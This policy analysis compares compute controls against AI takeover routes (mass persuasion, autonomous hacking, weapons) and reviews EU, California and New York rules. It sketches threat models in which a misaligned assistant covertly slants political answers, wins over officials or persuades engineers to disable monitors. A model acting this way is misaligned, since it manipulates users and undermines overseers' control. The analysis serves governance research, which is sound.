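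At the $2 per chip-hour that Erdil assumes, the basic campaign would cost about $30,000 with the small model and $740,000 with the large one. The first figure looks too low, because Erdil cites a 2024 commercial price of 20 cents per million tokens for a model of that size. At that price the campaign would cost $200,000, although the provider was also selling very fast replies. A moderately rich individual could afford any of these sums.

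The 25,000-chip case, by contrast, would cost around $36 million a month and fill a large data centre, the kind of facility that regulators can find. A limit on inference compute could therefore constrain a persuader that uses a big model and searches hard for the best reply, but only if it needs the extra skill this gives it. Even then, it would need much less compute if its conversations were of ordinary length.

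### Why governments can't simply lower the limit

If a campaign needs 20 chips, a government could in theory restrict anyone who wants 20 chips. Puri objects that ordinary users need that many too. Puri estimates the compute needed for five legitimate jobs and claims that each needs more than any campaign studied, but the paper's own numbers contradict this.

The botnet needs from about 10^4 teraFLOP (trillions of operations), for 50,000 short posts by a small model, to 6 × 10^5 teraFLOP. These figures don't include Puri's extra factor of ten.

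| Job | Puri's estimate (teraFLOP) | Compared with the botnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a recommendation system | 10^6–10^7 | Above the whole range |
| Predicting 559 protein structures | 10^5–10^6 | Overlaps the upper part |
| Four hours of object recognition in a self-driving car | 10^4–10^5 | Overlaps the lower part |
| A day of email screening for 1,000 staff | 10^2–10^3 | Below the whole range |
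| A day of transcription for a 20-seat call centre | 10^1–10^2 | Below the whole range |

Only one of the five jobs clearly needs more compute than the largest version of the botnet. The bottom two rows seem to contain mistakes. For email screening, Puri multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails each and 100 tokens per email and gets 800,000 tokens, but the product is 10 million. With the stated model of 500 million weights, the correct figure is about 10^4 teraFLOP, which raises email screening to the bottom of the botnet's range.

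The call-centre row seems to allow too little computing for transcription, though this problem is less obvious. Twenty people working for eight hours produce 576,000 seconds of audio, so the estimate allows fewer than 200 million operations per second of speech. The largest version of Whisper needs roughly 10^11, or about 5 × 10^4 teraFLOP for the day's audio. A smaller version would need much less.

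Even after these corrections, some legitimate jobs use no more compute than some campaigns. The policy argument still holds because it requires only that honest and harmful work use similar amounts of compute. By the corrected email figure, a medium-sized company's spam filter reads as many tokens in one working day as the largest simulated botnet writes in a fortnight. A limit low enough to stop the botnet would also apply to the filter, the protein research and the car.

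Puri considers the reply that compute limits would at least keep harmful campaigns small. That may be true of mass surveillance or drone swarms, which do more damage as they grow. It is also partly true of a campaign of 100 million long conversations, since 500 chips are harder to get than one. But 500 chips is an ordinary order for a business, and if a regulator asked what they were for, as it would have to, the operator could truthfully say they were for running a chatbot.

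### What a persuaded voter costs

The estimate so far leaves out the cost of recruiting the 100 million people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to find out what it costs to get people into a conversation. In their survey experiments, with 10,417 participants, chatbots running on two Claude models were about as persuasive as campaign videos, and both had an effect of roughly 5 percentage points after a month. The team then tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot.

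| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment to each person | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, the paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 |

In the first case, the team spent $199.74 on advertisements and got 55 conversations in which the person typed anything. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which about 5 cents, or just over 1%, went on running the model. Nearly all the rest went on advertising to get people's attention. If computing were free, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a dollar.

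The team estimated that ordinary campaigning costs $100 per persuaded voter, which makes the chatbots look cheap, but the comparison is weak. People in a survey have to watch the video, while people on YouTube can look away, so the team asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive outside the survey. The median answer was 14%, which would put ordinary advertising at about $7 per persuaded voter, but the $100 figure uses the lowest answer, 1%. The calculation also assumes that the chatbots keep 100% of their survey effect. The team acknowledges both assumptions, and its argument that attention makes up most of the cost of a chatbot conversation doesn't depend on either.

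Besides money, a campaign would need enough people willing to talk. When the team offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Getting 100 million conversations would require showing it to more than 11 billion people, which exceeds the world's population. The test was small, and a better advertisement might do several times as well, but that would still fall far short of 100 million conversations.

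Newer models should lower the cost per voter, since those Chen and colleagues tested for their 2026 paper clearly beat campaign advertisements. But they would not make it easier to get voters to start a conversation. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, notes that participants in the British persuasion experiments were paid to talk to the models, and doubts that people would engage in the same way unpaid. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* calls reaching people and holding their attention "the main bottleneck" for AI misinformation.

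Bots that post on social media don't need anyone to agree to a conversation, and the 2025 team suggests that flooding social media might be cheaper. But people still have to see the posts. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates influence campaigns with up to 100,000 artificial agents, and a post can change a simulated person's views only after the simulation records that the person was exposed to it. This is an assumption of the simulation, not a finding about people, but it is a good reason to measure a campaign by how many people see its posts rather than by how many posts it produces. Puri says the Brexit botnet is thought to have influenced the referendum, but its 65,000 tweets were a small part of what British voters could have read in those two weeks.

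A human operator or an outside copy of a model will therefore find attention much harder to get than computing. Both have to buy, build or steal an audience, so controls on advertising accounts, payments and fake profiles are likely to constrain them sooner than a limit on chips would.

### A model that people already consult

An authorised model may already have the audience. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews that cited Bloomberg. These users start the conversations themselves, and over 100 million of them pay to do so. A conversation in the Meta experiment cost $3.68, including 5 cents for inference. A model that already had users would need only the 5 cents, which its developer is spending anyway.

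Suppose that one user in a hundred asks a question related to politics in a given week, such as what a new law does or whether a minister is telling the truth. That would be 12 million people, more than ten times the number of conversations that Meta advertisements would yield from half the adults in America. A misaligned model could slant its answers to them without using any extra computing. Limits on inference compute could not single out the slanted answers, because they take as much computing to produce as honest ones.

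Chen and colleagues (2026) write that as people come to rely on AI for political information, a malicious actor who gained control of these systems could exploit that dependence quickly and on a large scale. A misaligned model could exploit it without anyone seizing control of the system.

Attention still limits an authorised model in some ways. An assistant that kept bringing up immigration when people asked for recipes would annoy them and soon make the news. So the model would have to wait for relevant questions and slant its answers too slightly for users to notice, which would probably persuade them less than models did in experiments where they argued openly for one side. Its developer's servers would also hold a record of every answer, so staff could compare what it tells different people. Simon expects people to discount information from AI systems they distrust, as they already do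 with politicians and newspapers. This protects people less when they have chosen the assistant and found it reliable on other subjects for years, but a single exposed case of slanted answers could change that quickly.

A persuader may not need a mass audience. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that can pay to shift public opinion under majority rule, and assumes that moving a whole society costs disproportionately more than moving a small group. In the simplest version, the elite pays to raise support to one half and then stops. An AI system that relied on the support of a few powerful people could stop much sooner.

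At the speed assumed earlier, a model with 200 billion active weights could exchange 10,000 tokens a day with each of 1,000 senior officials using less than four hours of one chip's time a day, although it would need several chips just to hold its weights. If it also reasoned privately, producing a thousand tokens of planning for each token in the conversation, it would need about 150 chips. A long campaign against well-protected people might well require that much planning, and nobody knows how much would be enough. But 150 chips is still a small fraction of what a company needs to serve a popular assistant, and a government using the model as an adviser would supply them itself.

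## Cyberattack and weapons routes, where computing and materials are harder limits

Compute controls are weaker against persuasion than against other routes to takeover only if those routes need more computing. If an AI system could also take power by hacking with a handful of chips, limits on chips would be weak protection against hacking too.

### What a simulated break-in costs

The best measurements of AI hacking ability come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an AI agent tries to take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a full takeover requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

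The agent's token budget covers everything it reads, works out and writes. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A persuader could use the same budget to hold 3,000 long conversations, or about 27,000 of the length that Chen and colleagues observed.

Bigger budgets help hackers steadily. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

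success rate = a + b × log2(tokens)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 5.4 points per doubling, so a 50% success rate would take about 650 million tokens, if the trend held that far. A limit on inference compute would therefore considerably reduce what a hacker could do. But the computing is inexpensive. Runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so even thirteen times as much computing would cost less than $800.

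Better models have made more difference than larger token budgets. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first full takeover of The Last Ones, one of AISI's two cyber ranges. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, each with 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16 steps and never completed the range. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Mythos Preview had also completed the other range by May.

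AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in the first tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed (12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that its quickest cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

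At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier for persuasion campaigns, $168 would rent five or six chips for 15.4 hours. Any limit on inference compute strict enough to prevent that would also restrict ordinary businesses.

One reason for the sudden jump from no successes to all of them may be that an intrusion is a chain of steps. If an agent has to complete 32 steps in a row, with one try at each, it will finish about 3% of the time if it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and about 72% of the time if it succeeds at each step 99% of the time. Real agents can retry, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that rarely gets in into one that usually does. Changing someone's opinion doesn't require a chain of steps like this, and in the UK experiments ten times the training compute added only 1.6 points.

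This makes controls on new models more valuable against hacking than against persuasion. If GPT-6.2 Astra had never been built, or a particular attacker had been unable to get it, that attacker would have gone without an ability that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't have at all. It is less clear whether a cap on training compute would have had the same effect, because AISI's results don't separate the effect of compute from that of better training methods.

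The simulated networks were also easier than real ones. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Results on real software and hardware were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used products but failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those in the top tier.

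### Sixty hours on HAWK

Taking over a country would require far more than breaking into one company. An AI system that relied on hacking would probably also have to do original technical research, for example to defeat protections that nobody has yet broken. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives the cost of one piece of such research.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is authentic. It was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, found an attack that halved its effective key strength. For the smallest version, the expected amount of computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.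 The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and no deployed system used HAWK.

The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for outside customers. At $2 per chip-hour, that sum would rent about 830 chips for the same period. The work probably used fewer, since a developer's prices also have to cover other expenses.

So one hard result cost about 600 times as much as a typical takeover of Zero Energy, but that is still within the $30,000 to $740,000 estimated earlier for the computing behind 100 million long conversations. Hacking therefore isn't obviously more expensive in total than persuasion, but a smaller budget reduces a hacker's ability more than a persuader's. A persuader with a tenth of the budget could hold a tenth of the conversations, each as persuasive as before, whereas a researcher who stopped after six hours would very likely have had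 no attack on HAWK.

Mythos Preview could also run its attack on HAWK and see that it worked. AISI found the largest gains from extra computing where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in code, cyber tasks and mathematics. It expects smaller gains where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

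Persuasion seems closer to the healthcare case. A persuader sees what the other person types but not what they believe, and it may not find out for months whether they act. In the UK experiments, frontier models gained little from choosing among a dozen drafts. However, AISI did not test persuasion. A persuader that could track what its followers did would also have better feedback than one that sees a single chat.

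### When stolen weights are expensive to run

These differences are relevant to the philosopher Toby Ord's argument about model weights in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). He considers what happens if developers improve their models mainly by using more compute for each task instead of for training.

1. Training compute for frontier models levels off at about the scale of GPT-5.
2. Developers get further gains by using, say, 100 times as much inference compute per task.
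3. Running a model at scale then costs much more than training it did.
4. Someone who steals or downloads the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference.
5. Therefore stolen and open weights become somewhat less valuable, and so less dangerous.

An earlier version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), makes the same claim without "somewhat". Ord also notes an exception for a thief who needs only a few excellent answers and can feasibly run a lot of inference on each. In that case the shift makes matters worse, because extra inference lets weaker models reach the level required.

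Computing costs are partly reassuring about hacking. Someone using stolen weights to break into 10,000 networks as hard as Zero Energy would need about $1.7 million of computing at GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost, and research on the scale of the HAWK work would add $100,000 for each result. This would be especially difficult for an outside copy of a model, which would have to steal or rent the chips unnoticed. But an attacker with one target falls under Ord's exception, because the $168 of computing needed is no obstacle.

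The Zero Energy results also count against the idea that inference is replacing training. GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job as its predecessor for about 40% of the cost, so the better model needed less inference. An attacker would still rather have Astra's weights than a bigger budget for running the older model.

Ord's argument does much less to reassure about persuasion. The earlier version offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute, in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute:

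effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Writing 12 drafts instead of one takes about 1.08 orders of magnitude more inference compute, which the rule treats as equivalent to 0.76 orders of magnitude more training compute. In the UK experiments, the persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points for each order of magnitude of training compute, so the extra drafts should add about 1.2 points. The experiments found gains of 2.32 points for the Llama models and 0.63 for the frontier models, so the rule is roughly right on average. A thief without enough compute for the extra drafts would therefore lose one or two points out of about ten.

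A stolen persuader remains nearly as useful with little computing power, so securing the weights matters about as much as it did before. This could change if winning power required long private planning between conversations. Ord expects inference to help most with tasks whose answers can be checked objectively, and a plan for winning power can't be checked that way until it has played out. But Ord also expects inference to help with tasks that take people a long time or call for methodical reasoning, and planning a political campaign over several years does both.

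### Cheaper every year

Whatever protection expensive inference provides also weakens with time. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the tasks above followed the same trend, their costs would shrink like this:

| Task | Cost now | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A typical takeover of Zero Energy | $168 | $13 | $1 |
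| The HAWK attack | $100,000 | $7,700 | $590 |
| 100 million long conversations with a large model | $740,000 | $57,000 | $4,400 |

The trend comes from benchmarks and may not hold for each of these tasks. Targets also change, and a company that fixes its weaknesses next year will be harder to attack than Zero Energy. Still, the direction is clear, and it matters more for hacking than for persuasion. Computing was only about 1% of what it cost Chen and colleagues to get a conversation through advertising, so a persuader who has to buy attention gains almost nothing from cheaper chips. A hacker doesn't have to pay for an audience, so computing may be a large part of the total cost.

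Open-weight models lower the price further. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of using 100 million tokens on a cyber range at the developers' advertised prices. It was about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro was clearly weaker on the cyber range The Last Ones, but GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier.

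Across its tests, AISI put the open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months in 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI analyst Barry estimates that the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind. If the lag stayed the same, anyone could download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027. AISI warns that the lag may change, because its figures don't show whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026.

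Developers who restrict access to their most cyber-capable models gain only months of protection. The delay helps if defenders fix vulnerabilities in that time.

Attackers already use the cheaper models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributes the attacks' low cost largely to automated hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers supply access to hosted models in breach of the developers' rules. An attacker can therefore get around weight controls by legally downloading an open model, or around customer screening by illegally buying access, and neither requires many chips.

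The same report gives two reasons to think hacking remains easier to resist than persuasion. These attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency says ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. They were also easy to detect, although future tools may be stealthier. A company can update its software and check its logs for intruders, but someone who has come to trust a persuasive assistant has no similar record to help them tell its good advice from its manipulation.

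### What a weapon still needs

Unlike hacking, using a weapon requires somebody to make a physical object, and a model can only help by providing information. A biological weapon requires a laboratory, equipment, biological material and people with practical skill. Its makers may also have to place a synthesis order, which is a request for a company to make DNA to their specification. An army of drones requires motors, batteries, munitions and a factory that can mass-produce the drones.

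Each of these inputs gives someone a chance to intervene. Suppliers can ask who their customers are, and many DNA synthesis companies check both the buyer and the sequence, though the rules vary between countries. Large purchases leave records. Laboratory and factory work takes time, and neighbours or inspectors may notice if it goes wrong. Every additional drone also needs another set of motors, while sending another persuasive message costs almost nothing.

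These checks apply whether the buyer got the design from an authorised model, an outside copy or a human operator using a downloaded one, and they still work after every control on compute and weights has failed. That matters because Ord himself gives weapons advice as an example of the exception to his argument. Someone who wants a few answers can pay for heavy inference on a fairly weak model, so the physical inputs may be the main obstacle left.

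Some materials are better obstacles than others. Enriched uranium is rare, hard to make and closely guarded, and it does not get 13 times cheaper every year. This weakens the comparison Hendrycks and colleagues draw between fissile material and chips, since each chip can do more as models improve. Drone parts are more like chips in that they are ordinary goods with many legitimate buyers, and a government that restricted them would face the problem Puri describes for small amounts of compute. Limiting the quantity of material helps less against biological weapons than against explosives or drones, because a pathogen can reproduce after its release.

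### Recruiting the people who supply the rest

An AI system does not need these inputs to persuade people, but it can use persuasion to obtain them. If it could win over the people who own laboratories and factories, it would not have to build anything itself.

Human groups have used persuasion to recruit people who could help them build weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, attracted scientists and doctors through its religious teaching, and some of them helped it build chemical weapons. In 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Recruitment had provided skills, money and premises, but the technical work was still difficult, and the cult's attempts at biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. A capable model might have supplied some of the knowledge its members lacked, which is a reason to expect the persuasion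 and weapons routes to be more dangerous together than separately.

Recruiting people also risks exposing the plan. Each recruit might go to the police, and the purchases still leave records. A supplier who doesn't know what the project is for is less likely to report it, but is also less committed and may ask awkward questions. Controls on materials would therefore keep some of their value against an outside copy or a small group of followers, because the persuader would have to win over enough suppliers without any of them revealing the project.

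Controls on weapons and materials would protect much less against an authorised model that advises a government. Export licences, laboratory inspections and limits on munitions are all designed for a state that is trying to keep dangerous materials from somebody else. If a trusted adviser persuaded a defence ministry to buy autonomous drones and put them under automated command, the ministry would place the orders itself, and the licensing office would have no reason to object.

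## Training-compute thresholds in European and American law

The main laws on advanced AI use training compute to decide which developers to cover. Under the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of compute must study the model's dangers and explain how it manages them. None of the three prohibits training above that threshold, although a proposed international treaty would. These laws can therefore help against a persuasive model only if its training compute is over the threshold and persuasion is one of the dangers the developer must study.

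### Europe names manipulation as a risk

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the current rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. According to an explanatory passage of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, that total includes the main training run and everything else meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. A European regulator could count the post-training behind the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, which the UK researchers could not do.

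Developers of these models have to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to doing so. It names four risks that every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and "harmful manipulation". The last means the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets may be large populations or important decision-makers, such as a minister whom an AI adviser slowly wins over.

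For each risk, a company that signs the code has to do the following:

1. Write scenarios of how the model could cause the harm.
2. Test the model, using at least the techniques and computing that a misuser could bring to it.
3. Bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless it can't find any or the model is no riskier than one it already considers safe.
4. Compare the results with its own limits, and add safeguards if the model exceeds them.
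5. Keep monitoring the model after release.

Because each company sets its own limits, there is no legal maximum for how far a model may shift people's opinions. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. That might be enough to repeat one of the UK experiments, but only monitoring after release could show whether an AI adviser could win a minister's trust over several years.

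The exemption from outside evaluation is a weak point for persuasion. To use it, a company has to show on quick benchmarks that the new model scores no higher than the old one, and know of no reason to expect a more dangerous result. The UK team found the 3.5-point difference in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o by having people talk to them. A quick benchmark would have to use simulated listeners instead, which may not respond as people do.

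The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Signing the code doesn't guarantee compliance. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that only official technical standards would create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

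The Act's definitions could also narrow the duty. A systemic risk must be "specific to" capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In the UK experiments, small models came within a few points of large ones, so persuasiveness in a single conversation isn't really specific to the frontier. A developer that had not signed the code could argue that such persuasiveness isn't a systemic risk. The Commission would probably disagree, since its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks. But the experts who led the drafting of the code want the Commission to state clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the code. On that reading, a developer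 might have to examine only the kinds of manipulation that need a frontier model. Those could still include the long-range planning that a takeover would require.

### California and New York count deaths and property damage

California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Every developer over the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize for the state the risks from using their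 models internally.

These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow definition. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
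- evaded the control of its developer or user

Persuasion isn't on the list, although some crimes that depend on it are. An AI system that blackmailed a bank's directors, or tricked investors out of $2 billion, could meet the definition, because theft includes theft by false pretense. One that persuaded voters to elect its chosen candidate would not, since that is neither a listed crime nor an injury. The government adviser from earlier might fall under the explicit exception for risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", because a defence department that put its drones under automated command on an AI's advice would normally be acting lawfully.

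The clause on evading control could cover takeover by persuasion. A misaligned model that slants its answers is arguably outside its developer's control, and the takeover might eventually kill many people. But the law requires a single incident, and a campaign of persuasion could last for years. Developers could therefore read the definition to include or exclude this kind of takeover, depending on how seriously they take it.

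SB 53 treats one form of manipulation as a critical incident in itself. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This rule is useful against a model that tries to influence the staff who oversee it. It doesn't cover deceiving anyone else, and a model that used true arguments to persuade an engineer to turn off a monitor might not count as deceptive.

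According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damages, caused through weapons of mass destruction or a model's autonomous conduct. The amended act, which the governor signed in March 2026, uses the term "catastrophic risk" instead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the act's definition of this term is the same as California's. Neither version of the act lists manipulation.

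| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish reports and, for large companies, a safety framework; report incidents | Nearly the same, with a new state oversight office |
| Is manipulation listed? | Yes, in the code of practice | No, apart from some related crimes and deceiving the developer | No, with the same partial exceptions |
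| Status | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The American threshold is also a poor guide to which models are persuasive. GPT-4o used an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training, so it falls below 10^26 unless its post-training used at least one and a half times as much compute as its pre-training. In the UK experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are both above the threshold.

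California's annual review is unlikely to fix this. A state department has to recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, but the law doesn't require it to reconsider the definition of catastrophic risk. The state laws also may not last in their present form. Pozza, Scott and White note that the New York act is in tension with the Trump administration's effort to replace separate state rules with a federal law.

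### What happens to a small persuasive model

These laws would miss a case in which somebody turned the 8-billion-weight Llama model from the UK experiments into a persuader and used it in Europe.

1. Training the original model took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The European threshold is about 13 times higher, and the American one about 133 times.
2. The operator fine-tunes it on 9,000 persuasive conversations. Even if each has 10,000 tokens, one pass through them takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the original total.
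3. The operator adds a scorer that picks the best of 12 replies. This makes the model more persuasive but adds nothing to its training compute.
4. The presumption of systemic risk does not apply, so nobody has to test the model for manipulation.

The model exceeds 10^23 FLOP, the threshold that Tech Jacks Solutions gives for ordinary general-purpose models. Its developer would therefore still have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data, though none of this would show how persuasive the model is.

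The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It would have to find that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A high score for persuasion might not be enough for a model that is weak at everything else. Even then, the duties would fall on Meta, which could not recall copies already downloaded.

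One European rule applies to a persuader of any size. The Act bans AI systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. *Recital 29* describes these as systems whose aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour and that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm, including harm that builds up over time. This suits a slow campaign better than California's single-incident test does. But a regulator would have to find the system and link it to the harm, and a persuader that kept to true statements might not be distorting behaviour in the legal sense. Since August, chatbots have also had to tell users that they are AI, but someone running fake accounts from a private computer is unlikely to comply.

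The European threshold also misses models that are harder to dismiss as a takeover risk than an 8-billion-weight model. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, puts the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that reasons at length before answering, at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold, although it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. o1 is no longer close to the frontier, but the example shows that a model can fall below the threshold and still match one of the leading systems of its day at reasoning.

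### Capability that a training total doesn't count

A model's training compute is fixed before anyone uses it, so the figure for the Llama model is the same whether people use it to help with homework or to run ten thousand fake accounts. Ansari cites four ways to get a highly capable model without passing a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute for inference, which requires no extra training.

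Ord's rule of thumb for trading inference against training implies that a persuader with one-thirteenth of the training would need about 40 times as much inference to compensate. The earlier campaign of 100 million long conversations would need 800 chips instead of 20. Talking with 1,000 senior officials every day would take one chip about six hours a day. The rule may not hold for a factor of 40, but a persuader with a few important targets could probably make up for missing training with a small amount of extra inference.

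The European threshold doesn't take inference into account, but Ansari goes too far in saying the same of the whole regime. Once a model is over the threshold, companies following the code must consider the computing available to the model's users and vary the amount of inference in their tests. The problem is that these requirements don't apply to models below the threshold.

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that most AI rules assume that a model's abilities come mainly from the compute and data used to train it, and that the developer can therefore discover its dangers before release. The paper describes three other sources of ability, which it calls "non-model gains". Its examples come mostly from reasoning tests and hacking, but each has a counterpart in persuasion.

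| Source of ability | The paper's example | A counterpart in persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More inference | A 4-billion-weight model matched o3-mini by combining many attempts | Choosing the best of 12 replies |
| Surrounding software | Google's Big Sleep, a model with a debugger and other tools, found an unknown software flaw | A system that remembers each person and plans the next conversation |
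| Special assets | Classified data or military hardware | A government's private files on its own officials |

The developer may not be able to test for these gains, because it can't try every piece of software that other people will write and has no access to secret files. A good software design also spreads freely once somebody publishes it. The paper cites research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have.

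The evidence on persuasion is more mixed. In the UK experiments, extra inference made frontier models little more persuasive, and giving them personal information about the participant hardly helped. But the participants were survey-takers in a single chat, and a file on a minister's debts or rivals would be much more useful. Nobody has measured what improving the software around a model adds to a long campaign.

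Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what software and inference can achieve. They accept that many of the impressive demonstrations used frontier models, but reply that as weaker models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level even if the best results still need the best model. The objection is strong for hacking, as the jump in results on Zero Energy showed. The reply is more convincing for persuasion, where the gap between small and large models is narrow.

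The paper proposes that companies building the most capable systems on top of other firms' models take on some of the responsibility. This might benefit Google DeepMind, where nine of the paper's eleven authors work. But they want these measures to supplement controls on models, and Ansari, who works at a university, reaches a similar conclusion. They also admit that the alternatives are difficult. For example, a cloud company could watch for unusual bursts of inference, which might reveal someone searching code for vulnerabilities, but a persuasion campaign running steadily on a few chips would produce no burst.

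### A filter for the most popular models

Lawmakers meant training compute to pick out models for closer study, not to measure danger, which makes these criticisms less damaging. The AI Act treats compute as one approximation of a model's capabilities, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was an initial way to capture the most advanced models. Compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet measure how persuasive the model will be.

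Hooker, one of the critics Ansari discusses, argues that risk doesn't rise steadily with training compute. The UK results for commercial models support this, since they show no clear relationship between compute and persuasiveness. A compute threshold can still be a useful filter, because the European code requires manipulation tests for any model above it. The American laws don't require those tests, so this defence doesn't apply to their thresholds.

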